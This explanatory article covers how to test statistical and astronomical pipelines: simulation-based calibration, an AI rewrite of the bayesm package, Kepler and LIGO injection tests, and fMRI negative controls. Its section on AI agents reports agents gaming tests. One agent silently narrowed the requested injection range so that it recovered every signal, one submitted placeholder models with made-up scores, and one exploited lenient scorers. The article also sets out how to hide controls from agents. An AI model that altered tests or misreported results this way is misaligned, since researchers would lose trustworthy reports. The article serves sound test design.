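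Repeating the test helps, but 20 runs can still leave doubt about whether a program is correct. A correct program's 90% intervals should contain the true value in about 18 of 20 runs, while the faulty program's intervals should contain it in about 15. A correct program would still get 15 or fewer about 4% of the time.

### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) uses more of the information in each run. Talts and colleagues set out the procedure:

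1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from that value.
3. Fit the model and take L independent draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many draws are smaller than the true value. This count is the true value's rank, from 0 to L.
5. Repeat N times and check that the ranks are spread evenly from 0 to L.

The ranks should be evenly distributed because the true error is like one more draw from the posterior. If we tested thousands of thermometers from the factory, the actual errors among those with an observed difference of 1.2 would follow the posterior for 1.2. The true error of any one of them is therefore equally likely to take any of the L + 1 positions among the L posterior draws.

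Suppose someone runs 200 rounds with 99 draws each and sorts the ranks into ten equal bins. A correct program should put about 20 ranks in each bin. The code with the wrong standard deviation would put about 36 in the lowest bin, 36 in the highest, and 14 in each of the two middle bins. A correct program would put more than 32 ranks in a given bin less than 1% of the time.

The shape of the histogram helps identify the fault.

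| Shape | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| Flat | No sign of a fault in this parameter |
| U-shaped | The posterior is too narrow, so the truth is too often at the edge of the draws |
| Humped in the middle | The posterior is too wide |
| Tilted towards high ranks | The draws are too low |
| Tilted towards low ranks | The draws are too high |
| Spikes at both ends | The draws may be correlated with each other |

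Correlated draws can make a correct program fail the check. Many samplers use Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each draw starts from the previous one, so neighbouring draws are similar. Talts and colleagues recommend thinning the draws, for example by keeping only every tenth one, so that those kept are nearly independent.

An agent also needs a rule for deciding whether the rank histogram is flat. Talts and colleagues found that an overall chi-squared test works poorly because it isn't designed to detect the particular shapes that faults tend to produce. A better rule is to add up the histogram's counts from left to right and check that the running total stays inside a band calculated for uniformly distributed ranks. False alarms become more likely as the number of parameters grows. If an agent tests 14 parameters at the 5% level and the tests are independent, a correct program will fail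 at least one test about half the time.

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) compares two versions of the same model, one in the simulator and one in the fitting program. A failure shows that something doesn't match, but not which part is wrong. Talts and colleagues used an accurate sampler but still got a U-shaped histogram, which indicates a failure, because they simulated regression slopes from a prior with a standard deviation of 10 and fitted the model using a prior with a standard deviation of 1.

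If an agent writes both the simulator and the fitting code from the same misunderstanding, they will match and the check will pass. To reduce this risk, a researcher can have someone who hasn't seen the fitting code write the simulator from a description of the model.

### The bayesm rewrite

Different checks caught faults in an AI rewrite of a statistical package. In a case study that Li and colleagues published in July 2026, Andrew Bai of the University of Chicago and Andrew Ho of OpenAI had GPT-5.2 rewrite bayesm in the programming language Rust. The original, first released in 2005, is an R package that economists and marketing researchers use to estimate people's preferences from their choices. Many of its models are hierarchical, meaning they estimate each person's preferences together with the average and spread across the population.

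Bai and Ho used the original package's results as the known answers for the rewrite. Samplers use random numbers, so even two correct programs give slightly different results. For each population mean, they divided the difference between the programs by the original's posterior standard deviation and counted anything above 0.25 as a failure. One test used data from 332 people who each made 16 choices among five options in a study of digital cameras. The largest scaled difference was 0.237, and the rewrite ran 2.3 to 9.5 times as fast as the original.

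This criterion covers only the means. The faulty thermometer code gets every mean right, so it would pass with a gap of zero.

GPT-5.2 had a complete original to copy for this part of the work. The agents then added two extensions that required them to make more decisions, and both extensions contained errors at first.

One extension added two samplers, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS). HMC uses the slope of the posterior to make long moves, and NUTS also chooses the length of each move automatically. Both work better when they take large steps for parameters with wide posteriors and small steps for those with narrow ones. The program stores the width of each parameter's posterior in the mass matrix. The agents' code supplied the inverse of the variance where the sampler needed the variance, so the widest parameters got the smallest steps.

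In the choice model, all the parameters had similar widths, so the width estimates were all wrong by about the same factor, and tuning the sampler's overall step size compensated for the error. The largest gap in any population mean was 0.095, well within the limit.

The error seriously affected a model for count data. One parameter, whose posterior was about nine times as wide as the others', barely moved during the run. Convergence diagnostics, which check whether a sampler has explored the posterior properly, exposed the problem. The NUTS draws for this parameter held as much information as only 224 independent draws, and Bai and Ho required more than 400. After the correction, the model converged and its largest gap was 0.10.

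NUTS also had an error in how it built the path for each move. The choice model had passed the comparison of means and the convergence diagnostics, but when Bai and Ho ran SBC, the rank histogram was tilted for one of the model's covariance parameters, which describe how preferences vary across people. The earlier comparison had missed this bias because it covered only population means. After Bai and Ho corrected the path calculation, the ranks were consistent with an even spread.

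The other extension copied a package called bayesm.HART, which uses decision trees to predict people's preferences from their characteristics. Bai and Ho compared the two versions on data from 946 bank customers, with 14 coefficients per person. As with the ERCC plot, the correlation was high despite large errors in individual values. The copy's predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's, but 11 of the 14 coefficients differed by more than 0.25 on average, and the coefficient of most interest was 1.20 standard deviations too low.

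The cause was a shrinkage setting, which controls how strongly the model pulls the trees' effects towards zero. The original adapts this setting to the scale of each coefficient, but the agents used one fixed number for all coefficients. When Bai and Ho tried other values, the share of variation explained for the main coefficient ranged from 6% to 27%, compared with 21% in the original. Choosing a value that reproduced the 21% would still have left the other coefficients with the wrong amount of shrinkage.

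SBC could have missed this error. If the simulator had used the same fixed shrinkage, the sampler could have fitted that model correctly and passed, even though the researchers wanted a different model. The comparison with the original package exposed the difference.

Bai and Ho restored the adaptive shrinkage and ran SBC on every corrected sampler, with 500 to 1,000 replications per model. The ranks were consistent with an even spread, which is good evidence that they had removed the large errors. However, their final histograms combine the parameters of each sampler, so a tilt in one parameter could cancel an opposite tilt in another. They also don't report how many of the 14 HART coefficients meet the 0.25 limit after the corrections.

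Giving the agent less code to write can avoid some of these errors. *AI4BayesCode* (Zou, Jiang and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which the agent breaks a model into parts and assigns each part to an existing sampler, such as NUTS. The agent can still describe the model wrongly, so the finished program needs testing too.

### When a sampler ignores the data

If SBC checks only the parameters, it can fail to detect a program that ignores the data. Suppose a faulty program never reads the thermometer comparison and always returns draws from the prior, N(0, 1). The true errors also come from N(0, 1), so their ranks are evenly distributed. The program's 90% interval is always −1.64 to 1.64, and it contains the true error 90% of the time. An agent could cause this fault by passing an empty data column to the model.

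Parameter recovery would catch this, because the estimate would stay near zero whatever true value the researcher chose. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, show that SBC can catch it too if it also ranks a quantity that depends on the data. They recommend the joint likelihood, the probability of the whole simulated dataset given a set of parameter values. In each round, the program calculates this likelihood for the true value and for every draw, then ranks the true value's likelihood among those of the draws.

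If the posterior is correct, the true thermometer error has a higher likelihood than a random posterior draw half the time. If the draws come from the prior instead, this rises to about 70% of the time, because the data were generated from the true value and the draws don't depend on the data. Modrák and colleagues tested a similar model with two parameters and detected the fault from the likelihood after a handful of simulations.

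Omissions are harder to detect with simulation-based calibration (SBC) when they affect a smaller share of the data. When a program ignored one of three data points, ranking the joint likelihood reliably exposed the fault after about 20 simulations. When it ignored one of 20, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations. Ranking the likelihood of the missing point alone exposed the fault much sooner, but someone has to suspect that point first. An agent that drops the first row of a long table could therefore pass even a large SBC run.

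Checking the joint likelihood also reveals some faults in how parameters vary together. Modrák and colleagues tested a program that got each of two parameters right separately but ignored the correlation between them. The program passed the check on each parameter but failed the one on the joint likelihood.

Other faults are easier to detect with quantities besides the joint likelihood. One example, based on a discussion among users of Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian models, involved a formula with an exponent that was off by one. The error biased the results only slightly, so a casual inspection would probably have missed it. Checking one of the parameters or the prior density revealed it much sooner than checking the joint likelihood did. Modrák and colleagues recommend checking the individual parameters, the joint likelihood and only a few quantities that matter for the research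 question, because each extra test raises the risk of a false alarm.

### Testing near the real data

Ordinary SBC averages over the whole prior, so it can miss a sampler that fails only for a small range of values. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (*Posterior SBC*, 2025) focus the test on values that fit the real data. They fit the model to the real data, draw a "true" value from the posterior and simulate a new dataset from it. They then fit the model to the real and simulated data together and find the rank of the true value among draws from the new posterior. As before, they repeat this many times and check that the ranks are evenly distributed.

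The real data must stay in the second fit because the first posterior now serves as the prior. An agent might reasonably fit only the simulated data, as in ordinary SBC. In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) use a version of the thermometer model to show that even an exact calculation can fail the check if it is fitted that way to data simulated from posterior draws.

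Säilynoja and colleagues tested a hierarchical model of 50 groups with five measurements each. The model can be written in two mathematically equivalent ways, but a sampler may work poorly with one or the other, depending on the data. Both versions seemed fine after 500 rounds of ordinary simulation-based calibration (SBC). Posterior SBC then showed that one version gave poor results on a dataset with large differences between groups, and the other on a dataset with small differences.

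The sampler had already warned of possible bias in 12% of the ordinary SBC rounds for one version. An agent needs to save these warnings as well as the ranks, because the ranks don't include them.

Posterior SBC can also clear a model that ordinary SBC flags. In a model of lynx and hare populations, ordinary SBC suggested a fault, but the prior allowed population patterns very different from the historical records. Posterior SBC found no problem near the real data. It was also faster, taking 2.5 hours for 500 rounds, while ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours for 250. However, the second fit uses twice as much data as the original analysis, so its posterior may be easier or harder to sample. If this is a concern, Säilynoja and colleagues suggest using only part of the real data in the first fit.

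### Costs and reuse

SBC takes a lot of computing time because each round requires a complete fit. If one fit takes ten minutes, 500 rounds take 83 hours on one processor, although the rounds can run in parallel on different machines. Talts and colleagues used 10,000 rounds for their simpler examples and 1,000 for a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya. Even with 1,000 rounds, the histogram for the HIV model showed no obvious fault, and a small bias appeared only in the running total of the ranks.

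Taking more draws from each fit doesn't make up for running few rounds. *A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (2026) used 200 rounds with 4,000 draws each and found good calibration, but with so few rounds, small faults could remain hidden. Modrák and colleagues suggest that about 100 independent draws per fit are usually enough unless someone can run many thousands of rounds.

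Simulation-based calibration (SBC) takes much less computing time when a trained neural network replaces the sampler, because the network can analyse a new dataset in under a second. Säilynoja and colleagues checked two such networks, which analysed data on brain activity and decision-making. Both gave satisfactory results in ordinary SBC, but posterior SBC showed that one was badly calibrated for a parameter that describes how long people take to process what they see.

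Agents edit their scripts often, so a full run of simulation-based calibration (SBC) after every edit may be impractical. Talts and colleagues note that even a few simulations can catch gross errors. An agent could run 20 simulations after each edit and several hundred once the script is final.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* reused a simulation-based calibration (SBC) result for a second analysis with the same statistical model and prior. The second analysis used input data from a different language model, so the paper treats the reuse as an approximation and supports it with new parameter-recovery runs. An agent that changes the prior or the likelihood can't rely on the old SBC result.

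Researchers can also use SBC to correct a posterior. Cai and colleagues deliberately made a posterior three times too narrow, then estimated from the simulations that it should be widened by a factor of 3.08. The corrected 95% intervals contained the truth 95.1% of the time. As with spike-ins, a fair test of the corrected posterior needs new simulations.

### A correct calculation with the wrong model

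SBC simulates its data from the model, so it can't show whether real data follow that model. In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for the kinds of errors language models make in Bayesian programs. They tested 200 faulty programs that all ran normally. Some used a Poisson distribution for counts that varied more than that distribution allows.

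Basic software tests, which checked only that a program ran and returned finite numbers in the right format, caught none of the faults. Simulation-based calibration (SBC), convergence diagnostics and comparisons between the model's predictions and the data together caught 62% of the faults and wrongly flagged 2% of the correct programs. SBC alone could not detect a mismatch between the model and the data.

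When language models wrote programs from scratch, 15% to 47% of the programs that ran had a statistical fault of this kind, depending on the language model. When Xu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that a faulty program had passed the basic tests, it fixed the program 25% of the time, compared with 75% when they said only that the model might be wrong. These two percentages come from a small number of attempts, but they suggest that an agent's instructions need to specify what a passed check covers, which for SBC is the calculation under the assumed model.

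## How do astronomers test a search by planting signals?

Astronomers often plant simulated signals in real observations, a step called injection, because fully simulated data contain only the noise that someone thought to include. Real instruments also produce glitches, gaps and slow drifts. In an injection-recovery test, astronomers plant many signals of known size, run the full search, and calculate what share it finds at each size.

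### Planets planted in Kepler data

NASA's Kepler space telescope monitored nearly 200,000 stars for about four years to detect transits, the small dips in brightness when a planet passes in front of its star. The Kepler pipeline adds up the light in the pixels around each star, removes disturbances caused by the spacecraft, and searches the resulting light curve (a record of brightness over time) for dips that repeat at regular intervals. A program called the Robovetter then picks out the detections that look like planets.

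Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2020) planted signals in the pixels of 190,128 targets for *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV*. Of these, 146,295 received a planet-like signal at the star's position. The rest received signals imitating eclipsing pairs of stars, which the Robovetter should reject.

For most stars, the researchers drew an orbital period between 0.5 and 500 days, then chose a planet size that gave a signal strength between 0 and 20. Signal strength is the combined signal of all the transits relative to the noise, and the pipeline reports a detection only above 7.1. A planted planet counted as recovered if the pipeline found matching transits at the right period, or at a third, half, double or three times that period.

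The pipeline recovered 45,281 of the planet-like signals, or 31%. That figure means little on its own, because Christiansen and colleagues deliberately planted many signals too weak to find. A recovery curve, which plots the share recovered against signal strength, is more useful. For stars with well-behaved noise and planets with at least four transits and periods under 350 days, their fitted curve gives these values:

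| Expected signal strength | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| 7.1 | 20% |
| 8 | 42% |
| 9 | 68% |
| 10 | 85% |
| 12 | 96% |
| 15 | 97% |

Even an ideal search would miss half the signals with an expected strength of exactly 7.1, because random noise pushes half of them below the threshold. Kepler recovered only 20%, partly because its search tries a limited grid of periods and durations, so it rarely matches a signal exactly. The recovered signals were typically measured as 5% weaker than expected.

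The curve levels off at about 97% for stars with well-behaved noise, but at 90% for stars whose own brightness varies more. Christiansen and colleagues also found that the curve differs significantly between pipeline versions, so they advise researchers to correct each catalogue with the curve for the version that produced it. An agent that edits its search has created a new version, so it needs to measure the curve again.

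### Correcting for missed objects

Suppose a search finds 8 planets of a kind that it recovers 40% of the time. The estimated number of such planets is 8 / 0.4 = 20. Chance makes this estimate uncertain. If there really are 20, the search will usually find between 4 and 12, giving estimates between 10 and 30.

When the planets differ, each detection needs its own correction. If pᵢ is the recovery rate for planets like detection i, the estimated total is the sum of 1/pᵢ. Six detections at 90% recovery and two at 20% give 6.7 + 10, or about 17 planets. The two detections at 20% contribute most of the total, so an error in their recovery rate changes the estimate most. No correction is possible for planets with a recovery rate of zero.

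These estimates assume that every detection is real, which astronomers must test separately on data without signals. They also include only planets that pass in front of their stars as seen from Earth, so astronomers use geometry to account for the others.

In *NEMESIS*, Feliz, Maldonado Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) searched data from TESS, a newer NASA telescope, for planets around 113,047 small, cool stars. They kept 525 distinct signals and, after corrections, estimated an average of 0.81 ± 0.44 planets with orbits of 1 to 10 days per star. They call this a lower limit, partly because all their planted planets crossed the middle of the star. Such transits last longest and are easiest to find, so the measured recovery rate is too high and the corrected count too low.

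The researchers in this survey did not inspect candidates by eye, because they could not have reproduced those judgements in their injection tests. An AI agent could judge thousands of injections, so a researcher can measure its recovery rate, provided that the agent uses the same model and instructions for the injections and the real data. Feliz and colleagues also compared their injections with real signals and found that known planets and candidates passed the automated vetting at 1.01 ± 0.07 times the rate expected from the injections. This is good evidence that the planted signals were realistic enough for that step.

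### Injecting the signal too late

An injection tests only the steps that come after it, as does a mutation edited into sequencing data. Suppose that before searching each light curve, an agent flattens it to remove slow changes in the star's brightness. If the flattening erases half the transits and the later steps find 80% of the rest, the true recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%.

If the agent plants its test signals in the flattened light curves, it measures a recovery rate of 80%. From 8 detections it then estimates 8 / 0.8 = 10 planets, when the right estimate is 20. Every step of the test has run correctly, and nothing in the output shows that the estimate is too low by half.

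*Scaling K2. IV. A Uniform Planet Sample for Campaigns 1-8 and 10-18* (2021) describes injecting signals after the early processing as the most accessible method but the least accurate. The errors astronomers have measured are much smaller than the one in this example. In *Survey for Transiting Extrasolar Planets in Stellar Systems*, late injection overestimated the probability of detection by about 0.03. In *The Occurrence of Potentially Habitable Planets Orbiting M Dwarfs* (2015), 4% of the planted planets that passed a test on perfectly flattened light curves failed a more realistic one. The first Kepler experiment, *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline I* (2013), found that individual transits kept more than 99% of their expected signal-to-noise ratio on average. But specialists had built and tuned those pipelines. A processing script that an agent has just written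 has no such record, so its test should start from the raw data.

Injecting signals late in the pipeline is still useful because it takes less computation. Kepler's pixel-level test had to rerun most of the pipeline, so it was limited to one signal per star. In a separate test, the Kepler team planted about 600,000 signals in the processed light curve of each of roughly 100 stars, which showed how far individual stars differ from the average.

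A test can also leave out the last stage of a search. *At the stellar noise frontier* (2026) planted transits in raw light curves but skipped the final vetting, which needed pixel data that the planted signals lacked. In support, the paper notes that vetting had rejected none of 16 validated planets, but with so small a sample, vetting could still reject up to 17% of real planets, at 95% confidence. When researchers test the stages separately, they need to multiply the pass rates. For Kepler, *Reliability Correction is Key for Robust Kepler Occurrence Rates* (2020) multiplies the share of planted signals that the search detects by the share of those detections that the Robovetter accepts.

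### Hardware and software injections

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space, produced, for example, when two black holes spiral together and merge. LIGO's two detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy each have two arms several kilometres long. A passing wave changes the lengths of the two arms by different amounts, and the detectors use lasers to compare them.

A software injection adds a simulated wave to the recorded data. A hardware injection physically moves a detector's mirrors, so the signal also goes through the instrument's control system and calibration. LIGO first used magnets to move the mirrors and now pushes a mirror with an extra laser (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016, *Validating gravitational-wave detections*). It uses hardware injections to validate the software ones, and large numbers of software injections to measure performance. *Compact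 Binary Coalescence Sensitivity Estimates with Injection Campaigns* (Essick, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 433 million injections for the first part of the fourth observing run.

### The blind injection of 2010

Before the first detection of a gravitational wave, the LIGO and Virgo teams tested whether they would recognize one. The analysts agreed to let a few selected colleagues secretly plant signals in the detectors, or plant none. The number of planted signals would stay in an envelope until the searches were complete, according to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*.

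On 16 September 2010, the injection team moved the mirrors of the LIGO and Virgo detectors together to mimic a passing wave. Within about a minute, the scientists on duty saw a signal with the rising frequency expected from a merger. They alerted partner telescopes, which photographed parts of the sky where the source might be, but preliminary results showed no afterglow. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so the scientists called it the Big Dog.

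*Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) reports a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 at one LIGO site and 10 at the other. The researchers estimated that noise would produce such a strong match about once in 7,000 years. They checked seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and other sensors for disturbances that could explain the match. One detector had a loud glitch nine seconds before the merger, so they removed it and repeated the analysis, which showed that the glitch was unrelated to the signal.

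A second search, which looked for short bursts without assuming a merger, gave a weaker result. Hayama (2011) reports that noise was expected to produce such an event about once in 3.3 years, too often to meet the search's detection threshold of once in 8 years.

The collaborations nevertheless concluded that they had evidence of a real merger of two black holes. They wrote a paper announcing it, an independent committee checked the work, and the members voted unanimously that the evidence was strong enough to announce a first detection. On 14 March 2011, with about 300 people in the room and 100 more on video, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was an injection.

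The planted signal represented a neutron star and a black hole, and its intended position was far from Canis Major. The injection team had used old software with an outdated model of the wave and a sign error in one detector's signal, so part of the "known" answer was wrong, as with the doubtful ERCC mixtures. Once the analysts accounted for these faults, they recovered the right values.

The exercise tested the detectors, the merger search, the telescope alerts and how hundreds of people reached a decision. One success in one attempt was not enough to measure the recovery rate, because it is compatible with a rate as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. Abadie and colleagues used large numbers of software injections to measure that rate. The exercise also did not test whether the collaborations would reject a convincing false signal produced by the instruments, or whether they would find a kind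 of wave that nobody had modelled.

The analysts also knew that any signal might be planted. Slides from LIGO (2017) describe this as an advantage because it gave every scientist a reason to doubt their first belief about the signal. But the secrecy depended on trust, and a technical note from LIGO calls such injections blind "only by convention" because members who broke the rules could find evidence of them.

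Biwer and colleagues reported that LIGO's first observing run after its upgrade had no blind injections and that none were planned. Riles, a physicist in the collaboration, recalls that when LIGO detected its first real gravitational wave in September 2015, members still needed the injection team to confirm that it had planted nothing. Anyone who plants controls among real data needs a reliable record of them, or a discovery could be mistaken for a control.

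### Neural networks and AI agents

Astronomers now use injections to test searches based on neural networks. In *Robustness of Sensitivity Evaluations for Gravitational Wave Detection Algorithms*, Koloniari, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) tested one, AresGW, on 28 month-long datasets of real LIGO noise. At a threshold that allowed one false alarm a month, AresGW found about 2,900 of 95,700 planted signals in a typical dataset. Allowing 100 false alarms a month raised this to about 5,400, so a recovery rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

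The result also depended on which stretch of noise was used and whether it still contained real gravitational waves. The test counts a real wave in the "noise" as a false alarm. This can raise the detection threshold, so the network appears to miss more planted signals than it would in clean noise.

A single recovery rate can hide a search's weakness at finding one group of signals. The search in *Searching for binary black hole mergers with deep learning* (2025) was about as sensitive as existing searches for heavy black holes, but had low sensitivity for lighter ones.

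When an agent runs the injection test itself, it can make the test too easy. Inguglia (2026), in *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis*, asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to plant 100 black-hole mergers in simulated noise and search for them. The search counted anything above a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 as a detection. In the first run, both agents found all 100, but the weakest signal had a ratio of about 123, so the search could hardly have missed any.

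Inguglia then asked for signals with strengths between 7 and 50. Claude Code raised the lower limit to 8, the detection threshold, without reporting the change, and again recovered 100% of the signals. Codex used the requested range and missed one signal, which it measured at 7.97. Even the requested range was a weak test, because only two or three of the 100 signals would fall below 8 if the strengths were evenly spread. The person responsible for the analysis should choose the injections and concentrate them where the recovery curve is steep, as the Kepler team did.

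A test also needs a careful definition of "recovered". *Stargazer* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models simulated measurements of stars' motions and asked them to find the planets causing those motions. On the hard tasks, the models' answers usually fitted the measurements well, but no model got the planets right in more than 6% of runs. On 20 real datasets with published solutions, no model succeeded. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but the results still show why a good fit shouldn't count as a recovery, since many of the answers that fitted well were wrong.

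### Hiding the controls from an agent

An agent that can tell a control from real data can treat the two differently. It might examine the control more carefully, accept a weaker signal because it expects one, or write code that returns the planted answer. The recovery rate would then not apply to the real data, even if the agent did not intend to cheat.

Agents do take such shortcuts. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round of work. In *gwBenchmarks* (Islam, Wadekar and Zhou, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted placeholder models with made-up error scores on four of eight gravitational-wave tasks. The researchers caught this by recalculating the scores with a scoring program the agents couldn't change.

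One way to hide controls is to mix them with ordinary inputs. *Exoplanet exploration in the context of the PLATO mission* (2025) compared human searchers with an algorithm on batches of 200 real light curves, after planting a transit in 40% of them. For an agent, a practical version has five steps:

1. Someone other than the agent chooses the signals and fixes the rule for a match.
2. A program saves the altered and unaltered inputs in the same way, so that file dates, headers or rounding don't reveal the controls.
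3. The program gives every input a random name and mixes them. It leaves out the original version of each altered input, because subtracting one from the other would expose the signal.
4. The agent analyses the whole batch without access to the answers.
5. A separate program scores the results after the agent has submitted all of them.

Controls should be rare enough that the agent doesn't learn to expect a signal. The agent may also need to work offline, as with the public truth set for NA12878, because it could otherwise look up the answer. The Gravitational Wave Open Science Center now lists the Big Dog by date and time as a simulated signal, under *blind_injection*.

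Ganesan's system used real data as the hidden answer. When an agent claimed to have found a planet, a separate program checked whether the predicted dips appeared in later TESS observations that the agent couldn't read. This checks the planets an agent reports, but astronomers still need injected signals to estimate how many planets it misses.

If astronomers adjust an analysis after the answers are revealed, they need new injections to test it fairly, as with a corrected posterior. Abadie and colleagues set aside about 10% of their data for tuning and excluded it when calculating their final limits on how often mergers occur.

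The answers also need to stay hidden until after the last step. In an earlier LIGO challenge, described in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010), one planted signal fell in a period of strong ground vibration, and a data-quality filter removed it from the main results. The collaborations planned to search the removed events for strong candidates, but someone revealed the answers first. They later found the signal there, but could no longer test whether they would have handled it correctly without knowing what it was.

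## Does the analysis find effects where there are none?

A program that reported a planet around every star would recover every planted signal. To catch this kind of fault, researchers run the pipeline on negative controls, which contain no effect, and count how often it reports one. At the usual 5% significance level, a sound analysis gives a false positive in about 5% of runs. Over 1,000 runs, its measured rate would usually fall between 3.65% and 6.35%, so a rate of 10% points to a fault.

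### Making data with no effect

Researchers can measure a sample that contains nothing, shuffle real data to remove the effect, or simulate noise.

| Negative control | What it removes | What it keeps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank sample | The substance of interest | Contamination and the instrument's real noise | A laboratory rarely has enough blanks to measure a 5% error rate |
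| Permuted labels | The link between a label, such as drug or placebo, and the measurements | The measurements and their correlations with one another | Shuffling the wrong units hides some errors |
| Shuffled features | All links between columns, because each column gets its own shuffle | The values within each column | Real columns are often correlated, so the shuffled data are simpler |
| Simulated noise | Everything the programmer left out | Everything the programmer put in | Real noise may behave differently |

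A shuffle that breaks real correlations can make the test too easy to pass. Suppose ten patients take a drug, ten take a placebo, and a nurse measures each patient's blood pressure ten times. Readings from the same person have a correlation of 0.5. An agent's script treats the 200 readings as if they came from 200 people, which makes small differences look far more certain than they are.

The agent then tests the script by shuffling the drug and placebo labels across all 200 readings. Each patient now has some readings under each label, so differences between patients largely cancel out. The script's false-positive rate is about 5%, and it passes. If the agent instead shuffles the labels by patient, so that all of a patient's readings share one label as they did in the trial, the false-positive rate is about 40%.

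### Brain scans with a made-up task

Recordings from a situation with no effect make a good negative control because they contain real noise. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in many thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers usually compare the signal during a task with the signal at rest. With so many voxels, some will seem active by chance. The software is therefore meant to limit the familywise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive anywhere in the brain, to 5%.

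Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested this claim on scans of 396 healthy people who had rested in the scanner with no task. They made up task timetables, such as ten seconds of activity followed by ten seconds of rest, and analysed the scans as if people had followed them. They then drew random groups and looked for activation within one group or a difference between two. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of settings, running 2 million analyses in total with three common packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI.

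Tests of individual voxels kept the error rate at or below 5%. Many researchers prefer to test clusters, which makes weak effects easier to detect. The software selects voxels that pass a first threshold, joins neighbouring ones into clusters, and keeps the clusters that seem too large to arise by chance. With a first threshold of p = 0.01, up to 60% of the analyses found at least one false cluster. A threshold of p = 0.001 gave much lower rates. Some researchers instead used an informal rule that accepted any cluster of at least 10 voxels that passed p = 0.001. This rule gave false positives in 50% to 90% of analyses with all but one of the programs tested.

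The cause was two wrong assumptions about noise. Neighbouring voxels have similar noise, so false positives come in clusters. To calculate how large a cluster could arise by chance, the software assumed that this similarity fades with distance along a bell-shaped curve and that the noise is equally smooth throughout the brain. In the real scans, the similarity extended much further and the smoothness varied, so large clusters appeared by chance more often than the software predicted. Earlier tests had mainly used simulated data, which would not have exposed the problem if the simulator made the same assumptions.

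A permutation test doesn't need that assumption. It repeatedly reassigns people to the two groups at random and uses the resulting clusters to decide how large a cluster must be. Its error rate was close to 5% for comparisons between groups. With a single group there are no labels to swap, so the test randomly flips the signs of people's results, which sometimes gave too many false positives. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, traced much of this problem to physiological artefacts that many people's scans shared, so the negative control wasn't completely free of effects. After they cleaned the data with software retrained for each set of scans and tested for changes in both directions, the error rate came close to 5%.

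Critics had also suggested that if everyone had the same timetable, the analysis might pick up something people really did at the same moments, such as reacting to the start of the scan. Eklund and colleagues gave each person a different random timetable, but the false-positive rates did not fall.

### How serious was the fMRI problem?

*Cluster failure* (2016), the final version of the first study, reported error rates of up to 70% and questioned the validity of "some 40,000 fMRI studies". It also described a 15-year-old bug in AFNI, which the researchers found while investigating AFNI's high error rates. Neuroskeptic (2016) collected headlines about the study in *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream*, including one in which *Wired* blamed a software bug for casting doubt on 15 years of research.

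The bug had little effect. In one comparison, fixing it reduced the error rate from 31.0% to 27.1%. The figure of 40,000 was also wrong, because it was an estimate of the number of all fMRI papers. The journal first refused the researchers' request for a correction because the change concerned interpretation, not fact. The corrected paper refers to "a number of fMRI studies".

In NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols estimated how many papers the problem affected. About 15,000 had tested clusters with a correction for multiple tests, and about 3,500 of those had used a first threshold of 0.01 or looser. About 13,000 more had used no correction. The estimate is rough because Nichols multiplied percentages from small samples of the literature. Even the 3,500 papers aren't necessarily wrong, because a strong effect could still be significant without the bias.

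In *fMRI clustering and false-positive rates* (2017), Cox, Chen and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, called the conclusions of Eklund and colleagues "unnecessarily alarmist". They pointed out that most error rates in the main results were 20% to 40% at the looser threshold and 5% to 15% at the stricter one. Eklund and colleagues agreed in their reply that highlighting the 70% maximum had given too pessimistic a view. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* argues that cluster tests fail only when the first threshold is loose, and that this was already well known. But according to NISOx, the rates were still almost always above 5% at the stricter threshold.

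In *Reevaluating "cluster failure" in fMRI*, Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada (2017) reanalysed real task data to guide readers of older papers. They found that nearly all clusters reported at the stricter threshold held up, but at the looser one, only clusters with a corrected p-value below 0.00001 did so reliably. Eklund and colleagues cautioned that this cut-off may differ for other scanners, software and group sizes.

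At the time of the first study, the default first threshold was 0.01 in FSL and 0.001 in SPM, so an AI agent that switched packages and accepted the defaults could have greatly changed its false-positive rate without a warning. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on *Cluster failure*, add that the results depend heavily on the resolution to which the software resamples the scans. A test on resting scans is therefore good evidence only for the settings it used.

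### Decoys in proteomics

Researchers who study proteins often build negative controls into every analysis. They cut the proteins into short chains called peptides. A mass spectrometer then breaks up the peptides and measures the pieces, producing a pattern called a spectrum. A search program looks in a database for the peptide that best fits each spectrum. It can return a best fit even when the right peptide isn't in the database, so some matches are wrong.

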